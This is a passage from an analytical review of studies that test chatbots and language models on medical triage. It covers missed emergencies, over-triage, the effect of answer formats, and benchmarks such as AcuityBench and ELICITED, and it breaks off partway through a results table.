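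Of the 40 changed answers, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Very few were errors, because only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. Among clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency department, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly fewer with a remark (15 of 112) than without one (20 of 112), a difference that could easily be due to chance. DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it describes the product as "easily persuaded by friends and family members".

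The test found no significant effect of race, sex or barriers to care, but it was too small to rule one out. In the same group of urgent cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16. The confidence interval for that comparison ranges from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage.

### Suicide alerts

ChatGPT Health can show a banner below its answer that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline. In the original test, one case described a patient who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no measurements, and in none of the 16 when it included normal laboratory results. ChatGPT Health recommended the same level of urgency either way, so the missing banner was a separate failure from under-triage.

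After a reviewer asked for more cases, the team tested five further scenarios. Across all seven, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior researcher, calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The banner did appear less often for patients with active suicidal thoughts who had identified a method (16 of 96 responses) than for those who had not (23 of 96). But all the banners in each group came from just one of its three scenarios. The banner also appeared in only 2 of 32 responses for the patient with the mildest form of suicidal thinking. The evidence that the alerts are inconsistent is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are inverted. In either case, users cannot rely on the absence of a banner as a sign of safety.

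### OpenAI's objection

An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how ChatGPT Health is meant to work, according to DHInsights. OpenAI intends the product for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions to add context, whereas the test used a single message. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their vignettes were complete, well organised and clear, so error rates in real use are probably at least as high. They write more cautiously in the *Peer Review File* that only direct tests on natural messages could establish the direction and size of any difference.

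OpenAI's objection is weakest for the 18 misses in which the message already contained measurements. A follow-up question could have added little to blood results that met the diagnostic criteria for ketoacidosis. The objection is stronger for the 15 misses in which the asthma attack was described only by its symptoms, because asking for the patient's peak flow might have changed the advice.

The study's own results do not support the claim of a lower bound, either. When ChatGPT Health had less information, it became more cautious with patients who could stay at home, and it missed slightly fewer emergencies (15 of 32, compared with 18 of 32). The trial by Bean and colleagues supports the claim better, because models did better alone than with members of the public. But those models are now old, and conversation was not the only difference between the two conditions. Re-tests in other formats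 suggest that requiring a single-letter answer may also have affected the results. Ranji says in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the deciding test will be how such tools perform in real-world triage.

OpenAI also told Pulse Today that it continually updates the model. According to the study log, the version tested ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model even by the standards of January 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI has since announced a service called Health in ChatGPT, to which the January results may not apply.

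### OpenEvidence on the same cases

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a platform for physicians that searches medical sources before it answers. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence under-triaged emergencies in 8 of 64 responses (12.5%), compared with 33 of 64 for ChatGPT Health. It over-triaged 68% of the patients who could stay at home, close to ChatGPT Health's 65%. Remarks by relatives had no detectable effect on its advice.

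OpenEvidence missed 25% of the emergencies described by symptoms alone and none of those with measurements, while ChatGPT Health missed slightly more when the case included measurements. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health often cited normal or nearly normal findings as reassuring, even for the patient it said probably had ketoacidosis.

OpenEvidence gave no level in 65 responses. All 65 were to cases described by symptoms alone in which the patient needed only home care or a routine appointment, so none of the refusals involved an emergency. Jia and colleagues count refusals separately and leave them out of the accuracy figures. Leaving them out seems right when the user is a physician, who can supply the missing data, but a refusal might worry someone at home as much as a false alarm would.

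The comparison depends on the same four emergency vignettes, so it shows that OpenEvidence handled two illnesses better but leaves its general miss rate almost as uncertain. It is also unclear whether the lower miss rate came with more unnecessary emergency referrals. The 68% doesn't settle this, because it concerns patients who could have stayed at home, and a system can send too many of them to a doctor without sending anyone to an emergency department unnecessarily. Testing whether OpenEvidence simply had a lower threshold for emergency care would require comparing how often the two products gave emergency referrals to patients who could have waited a day.

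### Fifteen chatbots on psychiatric cases

A much broader test gives stronger evidence of over-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. The cases covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders, drug use, confusion and other conditions. GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, wrote them to the researchers' specifications, and a psychiatrist checked each one. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a message of about 560 words from the patient or someone close to them.

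The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because it accounts for repeated use of the same cases and chatbots. Treating the 415 responses as unrelated would narrow it to about 4% to 8%. On average, the advice was 0.47 triage levels too urgent, and 763 of the 786 errors were over-triage.

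The table compares these error rates with those of ChatGPT Health on its clear cases. The scales differ slightly at the second level, which means seeing a doctor within weeks in the ChatGPT Health test and within one week in the psychiatric test.

| Care the patient needed | Error | ChatGPT Health | 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or routine care | Too urgent | 65% | 54% |
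| Doctor within a week or weeks | Too urgent | 1% | 80% |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | Sent to emergency care | 22% | 48% |
| Emergency care | Not urgent enough | 52% | 6% |

Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who did not take part in the ChatGPT Health study, said in Mount Sinai's press release that language models were "least safe at the clinical extremes". In the psychiatric results, however, the 15 chatbots were most accurate on emergencies and least accurate on patients who needed an assessment within a week, whom they triaged correctly only 20% of the time.

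The subject matter may explain part of the contrast. ChatGPT Health also erred towards caution on the few clear psychiatric cases in its own test, none of which were emergencies, giving 11 responses that were too urgent and 1 that was not urgent enough. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that developers may have trained models to be particularly careful about mental health. Such training would not necessarily help with asthma.

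Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. GPT-5.4 missed none of its 28 emergencies but sent 21 of the 28 patients who could wait a day or two to emergency care. Llama 4 Maverick missed 6 emergencies but sent only 2 of the 28 patients who could wait. Across these two groups of patients, GPT-5.4 had 6 fewer misses and 19 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 3 times as bad as a false alarm. If patients who can wait are ten times as common as emergencies, a miss must be more than about 32 times as bad for GPT-5.4 to be the better choice.

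The chatbots differed mainly in the cutoffs they used between urgency levels. Their overall accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, but they were about equally good at ranking cases by urgency. To test this explanation, the researchers made a rule for each chatbot that reassigned its answers to urgency levels while keeping them in the same order. On newly worded messages about the same cases, the rules raised the average accuracy of 13 chatbots from 51% to 68% without causing any of them to miss more emergencies. The gain could be smaller on new patients.

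These results depend on debatable labels too. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and pairs who rated the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time. When Weilnhammer and colleagues counted as emergencies only the vignettes that at least three-quarters of the clinicians had placed at that level, the chatbots missed 8.1%, which is higher than 5.5% but still far below 52%. The chatbots also recognised 96% of emergencies when they gave one sentence of advice without seeing the four levels.

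### One product or a general weakness

Rates of under-triage vary between language models. In the psychiatric test, seven of the 15 chatbots missed no emergencies, while Qwen3-235B-A22B missed 8 of 28. That model and Llama 4 Maverick together made 14 of the 23 misses. In the test of breathing problems described earlier, the worst of three newer models missed 22% of high-risk cases. ChatGPT Health's 52% is far above all of these figures, and at least part of the difference is specific to that product as it was in January 2026.

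The 18 misses on cases with measurements look most specific to ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence missed none of those cases, and six other models also missed none when Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave them the baseline versions with the original prompt. The cause could be the small model behind ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's instructions to it, or how the product used the measurements. The remaining 15 misses, all on the asthma attack described by symptoms alone, look much less specific to one product. The six other models under-triaged that patient in 8 of 12 responses, and all of OpenEvidence's misses were also on cases without measurements.

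In the psychiatric test, the misses came from only 9 of the 28 emergency vignettes. Seven chatbots under-triaged a patient with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone. Five under-triaged a person with dementia and acute confusion who was refusing food, fluids and essential medication. The chatbots often described the deterioration accurately but gave more weight to the absence of a suicide plan, violence or another familiar sign of an emergency. Similarly, ChatGPT Health cited the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

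Chatbots in general probably make this kind of miss, though some products make it much more often than others. Different chatbots tend to miss the same patients, so asking a second one protects patients less than one would expect from the chatbots' separate error rates.

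## Missed hazards in patient records, messages and consultations

Real patients leave out important symptoms, have several illnesses at once and arrive with incomplete notes, which makes their cases messier than written test cases. Researchers have therefore also tested language models on emergency department records, recorded conversations, messages to clinics, medication histories and requests for specialist advice. This material doesn't come with correct answers, so researchers either use the judgment of the nurse or doctor who saw the patient, which may be wrong, or ask experts to review each case. Expert review is slow and usually leaves them with a few hundred cases and very few emergencies.

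### Emergency department records

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. They compared the Emergency Severity Index levels the models assigned with those physicians had assigned on arrival. Their main measure was quadratic-weighted kappa, which modifies the kappa score described earlier so that an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. Scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.47 for DeepSeek v3.1.

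Weighted kappa penalises over-triage and under-triage equally, so it does not measure how many emergencies a model misses. The average direction of error can also be misleading. All seven models over-triaged on average, by 0.15 to 0.74 levels, but their errors differed greatly when predicting which patients the physicians would admit to hospital. Claude Sonnet 4 had a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 76%, and Qwen 3 had about 79% and 57%. GPT-5 Instant's triage levels were slightly too cautious on average, yet it identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients, with a specificity of about 85%, which is little better than picking patients at random.

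*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German university emergency department. The models' agreement with the triage nurses ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 on the same kappa scale. Only a prompt that led the model through the index step by step came close to the agreement reported between human raters. Benning and colleagues conclude that such prompting matters more than the choice of model. Most models were overconfident, and their answers varied substantially between runs in 23% of cases, so a patient's assigned urgency could depend on which run the nurse saw.

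Models do better when they only have to rank patients. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) describes a study in which a model read the histories of two emergency patients at a time and correctly picked the more urgent one in 89% of 10,000 pairs. The pairs covered all ten combinations of the five triage levels equally, so six in ten were at least two levels apart. Like the AUROC, this test doesn't assess the threshold for calling a patient an emergency, so a model can score well and still miss many emergencies.

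### Recorded conversations at triage

*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,057 recorded conversations between nurses and patients at three South Korean hospitals. The models received only the transcripts, which included vital signs only if someone mentioned them. They had to separate patients at level 3 of the five-level Korean triage scale, who may deteriorate, from those at levels 4 and 5.

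The recordings exclude the most critical patients (levels 1 and 2) because asking them for consent could have delayed treatment. The results therefore concern moderately urgent patients and do not indicate how often the models would miss a stroke or a patient in shock.

Lee and colleagues used two prompts. The basic one only asked for a level. The longer one added an example for each level and told the model to avoid under-triage when it was unsure.

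| Model | Basic prompt: sensitivity / specificity | Longer prompt: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% / 23% | 85% / 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% / 43% | 72% / 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% / 89% | 89% / 33% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65% / 58% | 84% / 46% |
| GPT-4o | 50% / 72% | 54% / 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% / 72% | 61% / 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% / 67% | 56% / 77% |

Lee and colleagues also report accuracy, which is a poor guide here because rating every patient level 3 (urgent) would have been correct for 72.0% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the basic prompt was also 72.0%, and no model exceeded 73.8%.

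The longer prompt cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's misses from about 244 to 82 and raised its false alarms from about 33 to 198. That is roughly one extra false alarm for each miss avoided, which is worthwhile if a miss is even slightly worse than a false alarm. But GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more urgent patients with the longer prompt, even though it included an instruction to avoid under-triage. A hospital would have to test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

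Some misses occurred because the models lacked information that the nurse had. Lee and colleagues examined 36 patients whom the three best models all rated less urgent than the nurse had. They judged that the nurse was wrong about three. Twelve of the other 33 had come from an outpatient clinic or another hospital, which the conversation did not reveal. The models also underestimated the urgency of some patients who played down their symptoms. They often rated patients with minor injuries too urgent when those patients mentioned pain or bleeding.

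### Errors in the recorded levels

These Korean figures use the nurses' own levels as the correct answers, so Lee and colleagues had emergency physicians re-examine 50 cases. The physicians agreed with the nurses on 46 and gave the other four a more urgent level. Nurses had put only 14 of the 50 patients at level 4 or 5, the non-urgent levels. If all four errors were in that group and those patients belonged at level 3, more than a quarter of the group were in fact urgent, and a model that correctly flagged them would have had those flags counted as false alarms.

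A model scored on its agreement with nurses can never score better than the nurses, who miss many emergencies themselves, as the large Californian study found. That study avoided the problem by measuring triage against what later happened to the patient. Wong and Wong (2026) did the same in Hong Kong in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, testing a system that looks up reference material before it answers. The system's triage looked better than the nurses' initial triage when judged by patients' outcomes. Wong and Wong suggest using it alongside nurses to flag triage assignments that look wrong.

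### Messages from patients

Patients at many clinics can write to their doctors through an online portal, where an urgent message may wait among routine ones. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues tested six models on 503 messages to an American epilepsy clinic. Five neurologists labelled each message as urgent or not, after practising on 50 others until they agreed closely. All five still agreed on only 384 of the 503. The table gives results for those 384 and for the full set, with the majority's label taken as correct.

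| Model | Unanimous labels: sensitivity / specificity | Majority labels: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% / 87% | 98% / 79% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 92% | 88% / 87% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% / 94% | 82% / 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% / 94% | 78% / 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% / 85% | 75% / 81% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69% / 98% | 57% / 95% |

The study had too few urgent messages to support the conclusion Moura Junior and colleagues draw from the unanimous results, that these systems "can safely rule out urgent messages". The published rates imply that only 13 of the 384 messages were urgent, and a perfect score on 13 messages has a confidence interval of 75% to 100%.

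Leaving out disputed messages also leaves out the difficult ones. About 60 messages were urgent by majority vote, and the neurologists disagreed on about 47 of them. GPT-5 Mini caught all 13 undisputed urgent messages but missed 13 of the disputed ones. Some of these misses may matter less, since at least one neurologist would have made the same choice. But a clinic has to deal with every message, so the majority results better indicate how a screening system would perform.

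By the majority labels, GPT-5 missed 6 fewer urgent messages than GPT-4o but raised 36 more false alarms. So GPT-5 is the better choice if missing an urgent message is more than 6 times as bad as flagging a routine one as urgent.

People also send medical questions to websites where the doctor has never met the patient. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had models sort 300 such questions into four levels, from self-care to emergency. They had used keywords to find more emergencies, but their test set still contained only 26. The four models that did best overall, all small or old, recognised between 11 of the emergencies (42%, Llama 3.1 8B) and 17 (65%, Claude Haiku 4.5). These models' published scores imply specificities of about 89 to 93%.

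Whenever these four models missed an emergency, they rated it only one level too low and recommended review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, as ChatGPT Health did with the asthma attack.

The labels in this test are weaker than those in the epilepsy study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted them, and two researchers then changed 38% of them, without a clinician to settle doubtful cases. Their guideline also required the more urgent level when two seemed plausible, so some of the 26 emergencies may be borderline.

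### Medication reviews

A medication review looks for dangers in everything a patient takes, such as two drugs that interact or one that the patient's kidneys can no longer handle. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b review the records of 277 adults in north-west England. An experienced clinician judged its answers and found that 206 patients had a problem that required action. The model flagged all 206 (100% sensitivity) and also flagged 12 of the other 71 (83.1% specificity).

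The model's answer was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). That figure overstates how well it handled patients with problems, because 59 of the 130 had none. Among the 206 patients with a problem, it identified the problems correctly in 121 and also proposed the right action in 71 of those, so its answer was fully correct for about a third of the 206.

Flagging a patient and resolving the patient's problems are different tasks. If someone taking ten medicines has three problems, flagging requires one yes-or-no judgement, and noticing any of the three is enough. Resolving them requires finding all three, weighing each against the patient's other illnesses, and making the changes in a safe order. In 28 of the 206 patients, everything on the model's list was right, but it had left out another problem. These patients still count as caught in the 100% sensitivity figure.

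Most failures came from poor use of context rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Normand and colleagues classed only 25 of 178 failures as factual errors. For one patient, the model noticed a dangerous combination of methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, and an anti-inflammatory painkiller. It recommended withholding the methotrexate, which could have let a serious illness return. Asking the specialist would have been safer. The model also advised a woman to stop her contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative, which would have left her without contraception.

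The consequences would mostly have been minor. A clinician judged that, if someone followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, the abrupt withdrawal of a heart drug, might cause severe harm. A pharmacist could prevent much of this harm by reviewing the whole record after every flag instead of simply accepting the proposed change, as a busy doctor might.

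The 100% figure is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's answer before making a judgement and may have been inclined to agree with it. The model's results also varied between runs. When Normand and colleagues ran it again, it flagged the same patients 96.4% of the time. Among patients it had initially passed as safe, it raised no problem in only 62.9% of repeat runs.

The team also deliberately chose many high-risk patients, so 94.5% of the model's flags were correct. If only 10% of patients had a problem, that share would fall to about 40% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

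Normand and colleagues needed a clinician because they could not get the correct answers from the records. Family doctors use codes to record whether a medication review found a problem. But they changed patients' medicines within three months about as often after reviews coded as finding a problem (30.8%) as after reviews coded as finding none (30.2%).

### Requests for specialist advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists electronically. The 2026 revision has 1,100 tasks, made up of 100 cases from ten specialties and ten variants of each case that change some details but not the right advice. Physicians altered details such as ages and laboratory values to protect patients' privacy, and sometimes added missing information, so the cases are somewhat cleaner than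 the originals.

The benchmark scores each action that a model recommends or leaves out. Wu and colleagues used eight language models to generate possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and physicians condensed these to 4,249. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings. A 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, 4 to 6 means that its value is uncertain, and 9 means that leaving it out could cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe. Another language model then compares each answer with these ratings. Its judgments agreed with physicians' judgments about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

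Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice, but the worst lowered that rate by only about a third. Every model performed worse on variants of the cases, although the right advice had not changed.

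More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the model failed to recommend something the patient needed. The 37% for doing nothing is also the share of cases that required at least one critical action. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe cases involved an omission, it left out a critical action in roughly half of the cases that required one. That is much worse than the overall figure of 24.6%, and closer to what sensitivity measures.

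In one case, a model made the less common error of recommending something harmful. A woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to prevent a reaction. This dangerous advice is at least visible in the answer, so a doctor can question it more easily than an omission.

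Some of the omissions may be less serious than they sound. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which the doctor's question may not have seemed to call for. Prompts that asked for complete advice improved the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools. These doubts apply less to the severe omissions, since three physicians had independently agreed that leaving out the action could do serious harm.

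The benchmark's overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24, whether they are omissions or harmful recommendations, so it does not show how one kind of error should be weighed against the other. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they produced a stable ranking of models, not because they judged a severe error to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. The cases came from outpatient care and were generally not urgent, so the results are weak evidence of how the same systems would handle emergencies.

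A second model can catch some of the errors. Having a model review an answer from another company's model raised scores by 2.6 percentage points more, on average, than having it review its own. The benefit depended on a strong model making the final revision. The models' errors differed enough here for a second model to help, whereas chatbots in the psychiatric test described earlier tended to miss the same patients.

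### Physicians with a model's help

Doctors can reject a model's advice and may know something it left out, so Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians in internal, family, emergency and general medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six of the benchmark's cases. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything for the last two.

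The physicians' plans scored modestly higher when AI was available, but still lower than the plans many of the models produced alone. Some physicians never used the AI, and those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Plans by physicians who used AI scored much higher than plans by those who did not, but this comparison was not randomised, and the physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in other ways.

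GPT-5.4 often gave physicians good recommendations that they left out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than either their original plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone, because the physicians had also thought of useful actions that the model missed.

It is unclear why the physicians left out good advice. If a physician overlooked a critical test in a long answer, a real patient could have been harmed. If the physician thought a step was too obvious to write down, the patient would probably have received it anyway, although the plan would still have lost marks.

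## How answer format and missing information change the result

The prompt in the ChatGPT Health study required the model to answer with one of four letters and ruled out follow-up questions. Both rules could affect how many emergencies a model seems to miss. A forced-choice test requires the model to pick one of a few given options, while a free-text test lets it answer in its own words. Switching between these formats can turn a case that a model always misses into one it never misses, but it makes models miss other cases more often.

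### One asthma attack in two formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote a description of an asthma attack that needed emergency care and gave it to five models, 25 times in each answer format. In free text, all five models recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs (16%), Gemini 3 Flash in 6 (24%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time.

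Requiring a letter answer seems to have mattered more than the prompt's other rules. In a smaller test on asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, GPT-5.2 got 5 of 10 answers right when it had to choose a letter. Adding a ban on questions, a word limit or an instruction to use only the information in the message didn't change its score. When it could answer in free text, it got all 10 right.

The Claude models also sometimes erred under forced choice. When the researchers reworded the asthma case in a patient's voice, Claude Opus 4.6 chose an option that was not urgent enough in all five runs. On the 16 versions of the original study's symptom-only asthma case, run with the original prompt, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care all 16 times and Claude Opus only 7 times, so a change of wording reversed which of the two models looked dangerous. For the original ketoacidosis case, Claude Opus chose emergency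 care in all 8 versions without a relative's reassuring remark, but in only 1 of the 8 with one. ChatGPT Health showed no such weakness on clear emergencies.

### The original cases in four formats

A second experiment tested six models on all 60 baseline vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient's message with the same facts, and a physician checked the messages. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the free-text answers, assigning each the urgency level that best matched its main recommendation. The table shows accuracy on all 60 vignettes and the share of answers that under-triaged the four clear emergencies.

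| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but the rate of missed emergencies tripled. This time free text looked more dangerous. An earlier version of the paper presented natural conversation as a remedy for the failures, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say the evidence does not support this in general.

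The models' free-text "misses" were less serious than the word suggests. All were scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, because the scale has no level for same-day care. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically recognised the likely illness and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately. They also told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. Someone who followed those instructions would probably be safe. For the asthma attack, the models advised being seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. That advice is riskier, because the patient might choose a clinic that cannot treat a severe attack.

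About 60% of all free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. The experiment ended before the patient could reply. The experiment also generated a new answer for each format, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The emergency rates again come from four vignettes about two illnesses.

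The instructions given with a case also affect accuracy. In a single run on the patients' messages, the researchers told models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone should see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest in the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66.7%, compared with 81.7% when the prompt asked only for a letter as its answer.

### AcuityBench

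Linzmayer and colleagues compared the formats on a much larger dataset, AcuityBench. Its 914 cases come from chatbot conversations, medical forum posts, patient portal messages and two sets of vignettes. The main comparison covers the 527 cases on which physicians agreed on a single level, about half of them emergencies. Each of twelve models answered every case five times per format, and the level it chose most often counted as its answer.

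In one format, the model chose a letter. In the other, it replied as it would to an ordinary user, and GPT-4.1 classified the level of urgency the reply conveyed. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy: letter / conversation | Over-triage: letter / conversation | Under-triage: letter / conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% / 71.9% | 7.7% / 2.5% | 7.1% / 25.6% |
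| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% / 77.2% | 14.2% / 4.9% | 8.5% / 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% / 76.7% | 18.2% / 6.8% | 2.5% / 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% / 78.0% | 25.1% / 8.0% | 4.2% / 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% / 61.9% | 31.3% / 2.5% | 15.4% / 35.7% |

All twelve models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation. GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in both formats despite a large shift in its errors, with about one more under-triage error for each over-triage error it avoided. Claude Opus 4.7 made between three and four more under-triage errors for each over-triage error it avoided. The trade-off was more favorable for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose over-triage rate fell by 17.1 percentage points while its under-triage rate rose by 9.8 points. On these cases, that is an improvement unless an under-triage error is more than about 1.7 times as bad as an over-triage error.

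The 25.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 includes not only missed emergencies but also patients whom the model told to stay at home when they should have seen a doctor within weeks. Across the twelve models, conversation improved accuracy at the two lower levels of urgency and reduced it at the two higher ones. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time. In emergencies, models often began with advice to call a doctor or visit urgent care and listed the reasons for going to an emergency department further down.

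### Reconciling the two sets of results

The contradiction is mainly between the first asthma experiment and the later results. In both AcuityBench and the four-format experiment, conversational answers to emergencies tend to score as less urgent. The two are not fully independent, because AcuityBench includes 78 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study, but those make up less than a tenth of its cases.

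One likely reason for the difference is how obvious the emergencies were. In the ketoacidosis case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, the patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly. Models advised emergency care every time in both formats. The patient in the original case was thirsty and slightly nauseated but could still drink, and models often hedged when they answered the version without measurements in free text. When models replied in free text to patient-style messages about the researchers' own asthma case, 90% of the answers advised emergency care. None of the 12 answers did so for the original asthma case when it was written as a patient's message without measurements. Language models helped write the researchers' own cases, and the researchers acknowledge that the phrasing may have hinted at the answer.

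The proportion of emergencies explains less. Emergencies made up 7 of the 17 scenarios in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' first set and half of the clear cases in AcuityBench. But their proportion does affect overall accuracy. Conversation helps with patients who can wait, so most models would look more accurate in that format on a set with few emergencies, even if they missed the same share of emergencies.

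The measured miss rate also varies with the judge model. In the four-format experiment, two judge models classified the same six free-text answers to the original wording of the ketoacidosis case without measurements. One classified 1 of the 6 as sending the patient to emergency care, and the other classified 5 that way, so the miss rate was either 83% or 17%.

Linzmayer and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1, more thoroughly. Two of the researchers labelled 132 replies by the same rules. Of the replies they could classify, GPT-4.1 agreed with one researcher on 75% and the other on 84%. The two researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The judge's labels were not systematically lower than theirs, so a biased judge is unlikely to explain the extra under-triage. The rules might explain some of it. A reply counts as emergency advice only if one of its main recommendations is a clear and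 direct referral to emergency care. Advice to be seen today, and to go to hospital if a reading is high, fits neither that level nor the one below.

That vagueness is partly a scoring problem and partly a real danger. A careful reader with a glucose meter can follow a conditional plan, but a frightened one may remember only the first line, which told them to call their doctor. Linzmayer and colleagues tested whether people could apply their rules consistently, not what a patient would do after reading the reply. Nobody in either study gave the answers to patients.

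Requiring a letter as the answer also affects models differently. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* that answering in free text instead made a small version of Google's Gemma 3 more accurate and a larger version less accurate.

The conversational figures are the better guide for a chatbot, though they cover only its first reply. The letter figures are more relevant to software that sorts messages by an assigned level. A developer who tests Claude Opus 4.7 with letter answers and then releases it as a chatbot would expect 7% under-triage, but AcuityBench found 26% in conversational replies.

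### Questioning a simulated patient

Missing facts are a separate cause of error that can persist in any answer format, since changing the format does not change the facts of a case. A patient may not know that a symptom matters, and the model's questions may not cover it.

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) presents a test in which models must ask for missing patient information, using records of 4,041 emergency department visits. The model being tested plays the triage nurse and is given the patient's age, sex, vital signs and some earlier diagnoses. A second model plays the patient and reveals the symptoms, pain score and home medicines in conversation. A checking program traces each new fact to the record, so symptoms invented by the simulated patient don't count. The interview ends after at most ten questions.

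After two questions, the models had obtained 19 to 20% of the facts the patient could report, and after six they had 53 to 54%. Their results then diverged, and they finished with between 58% and 68%. The best models tended to combine specific questions about symptoms with open-ended ones that let the patient raise something new. Many of the facts the models missed were about home medicines, and a triage nurse with little time would leave some of these out too.

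A separate experiment measured triage. Every model read the same finished conversations, instead of its own interviews, and predicted the recorded Emergency Severity Index level. The table shows both results for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Facts obtained in its own interviews | Under-triage on finished conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68% | 62% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 68% | 41% |
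| GPT-5.6 | 66% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64% | 34% |
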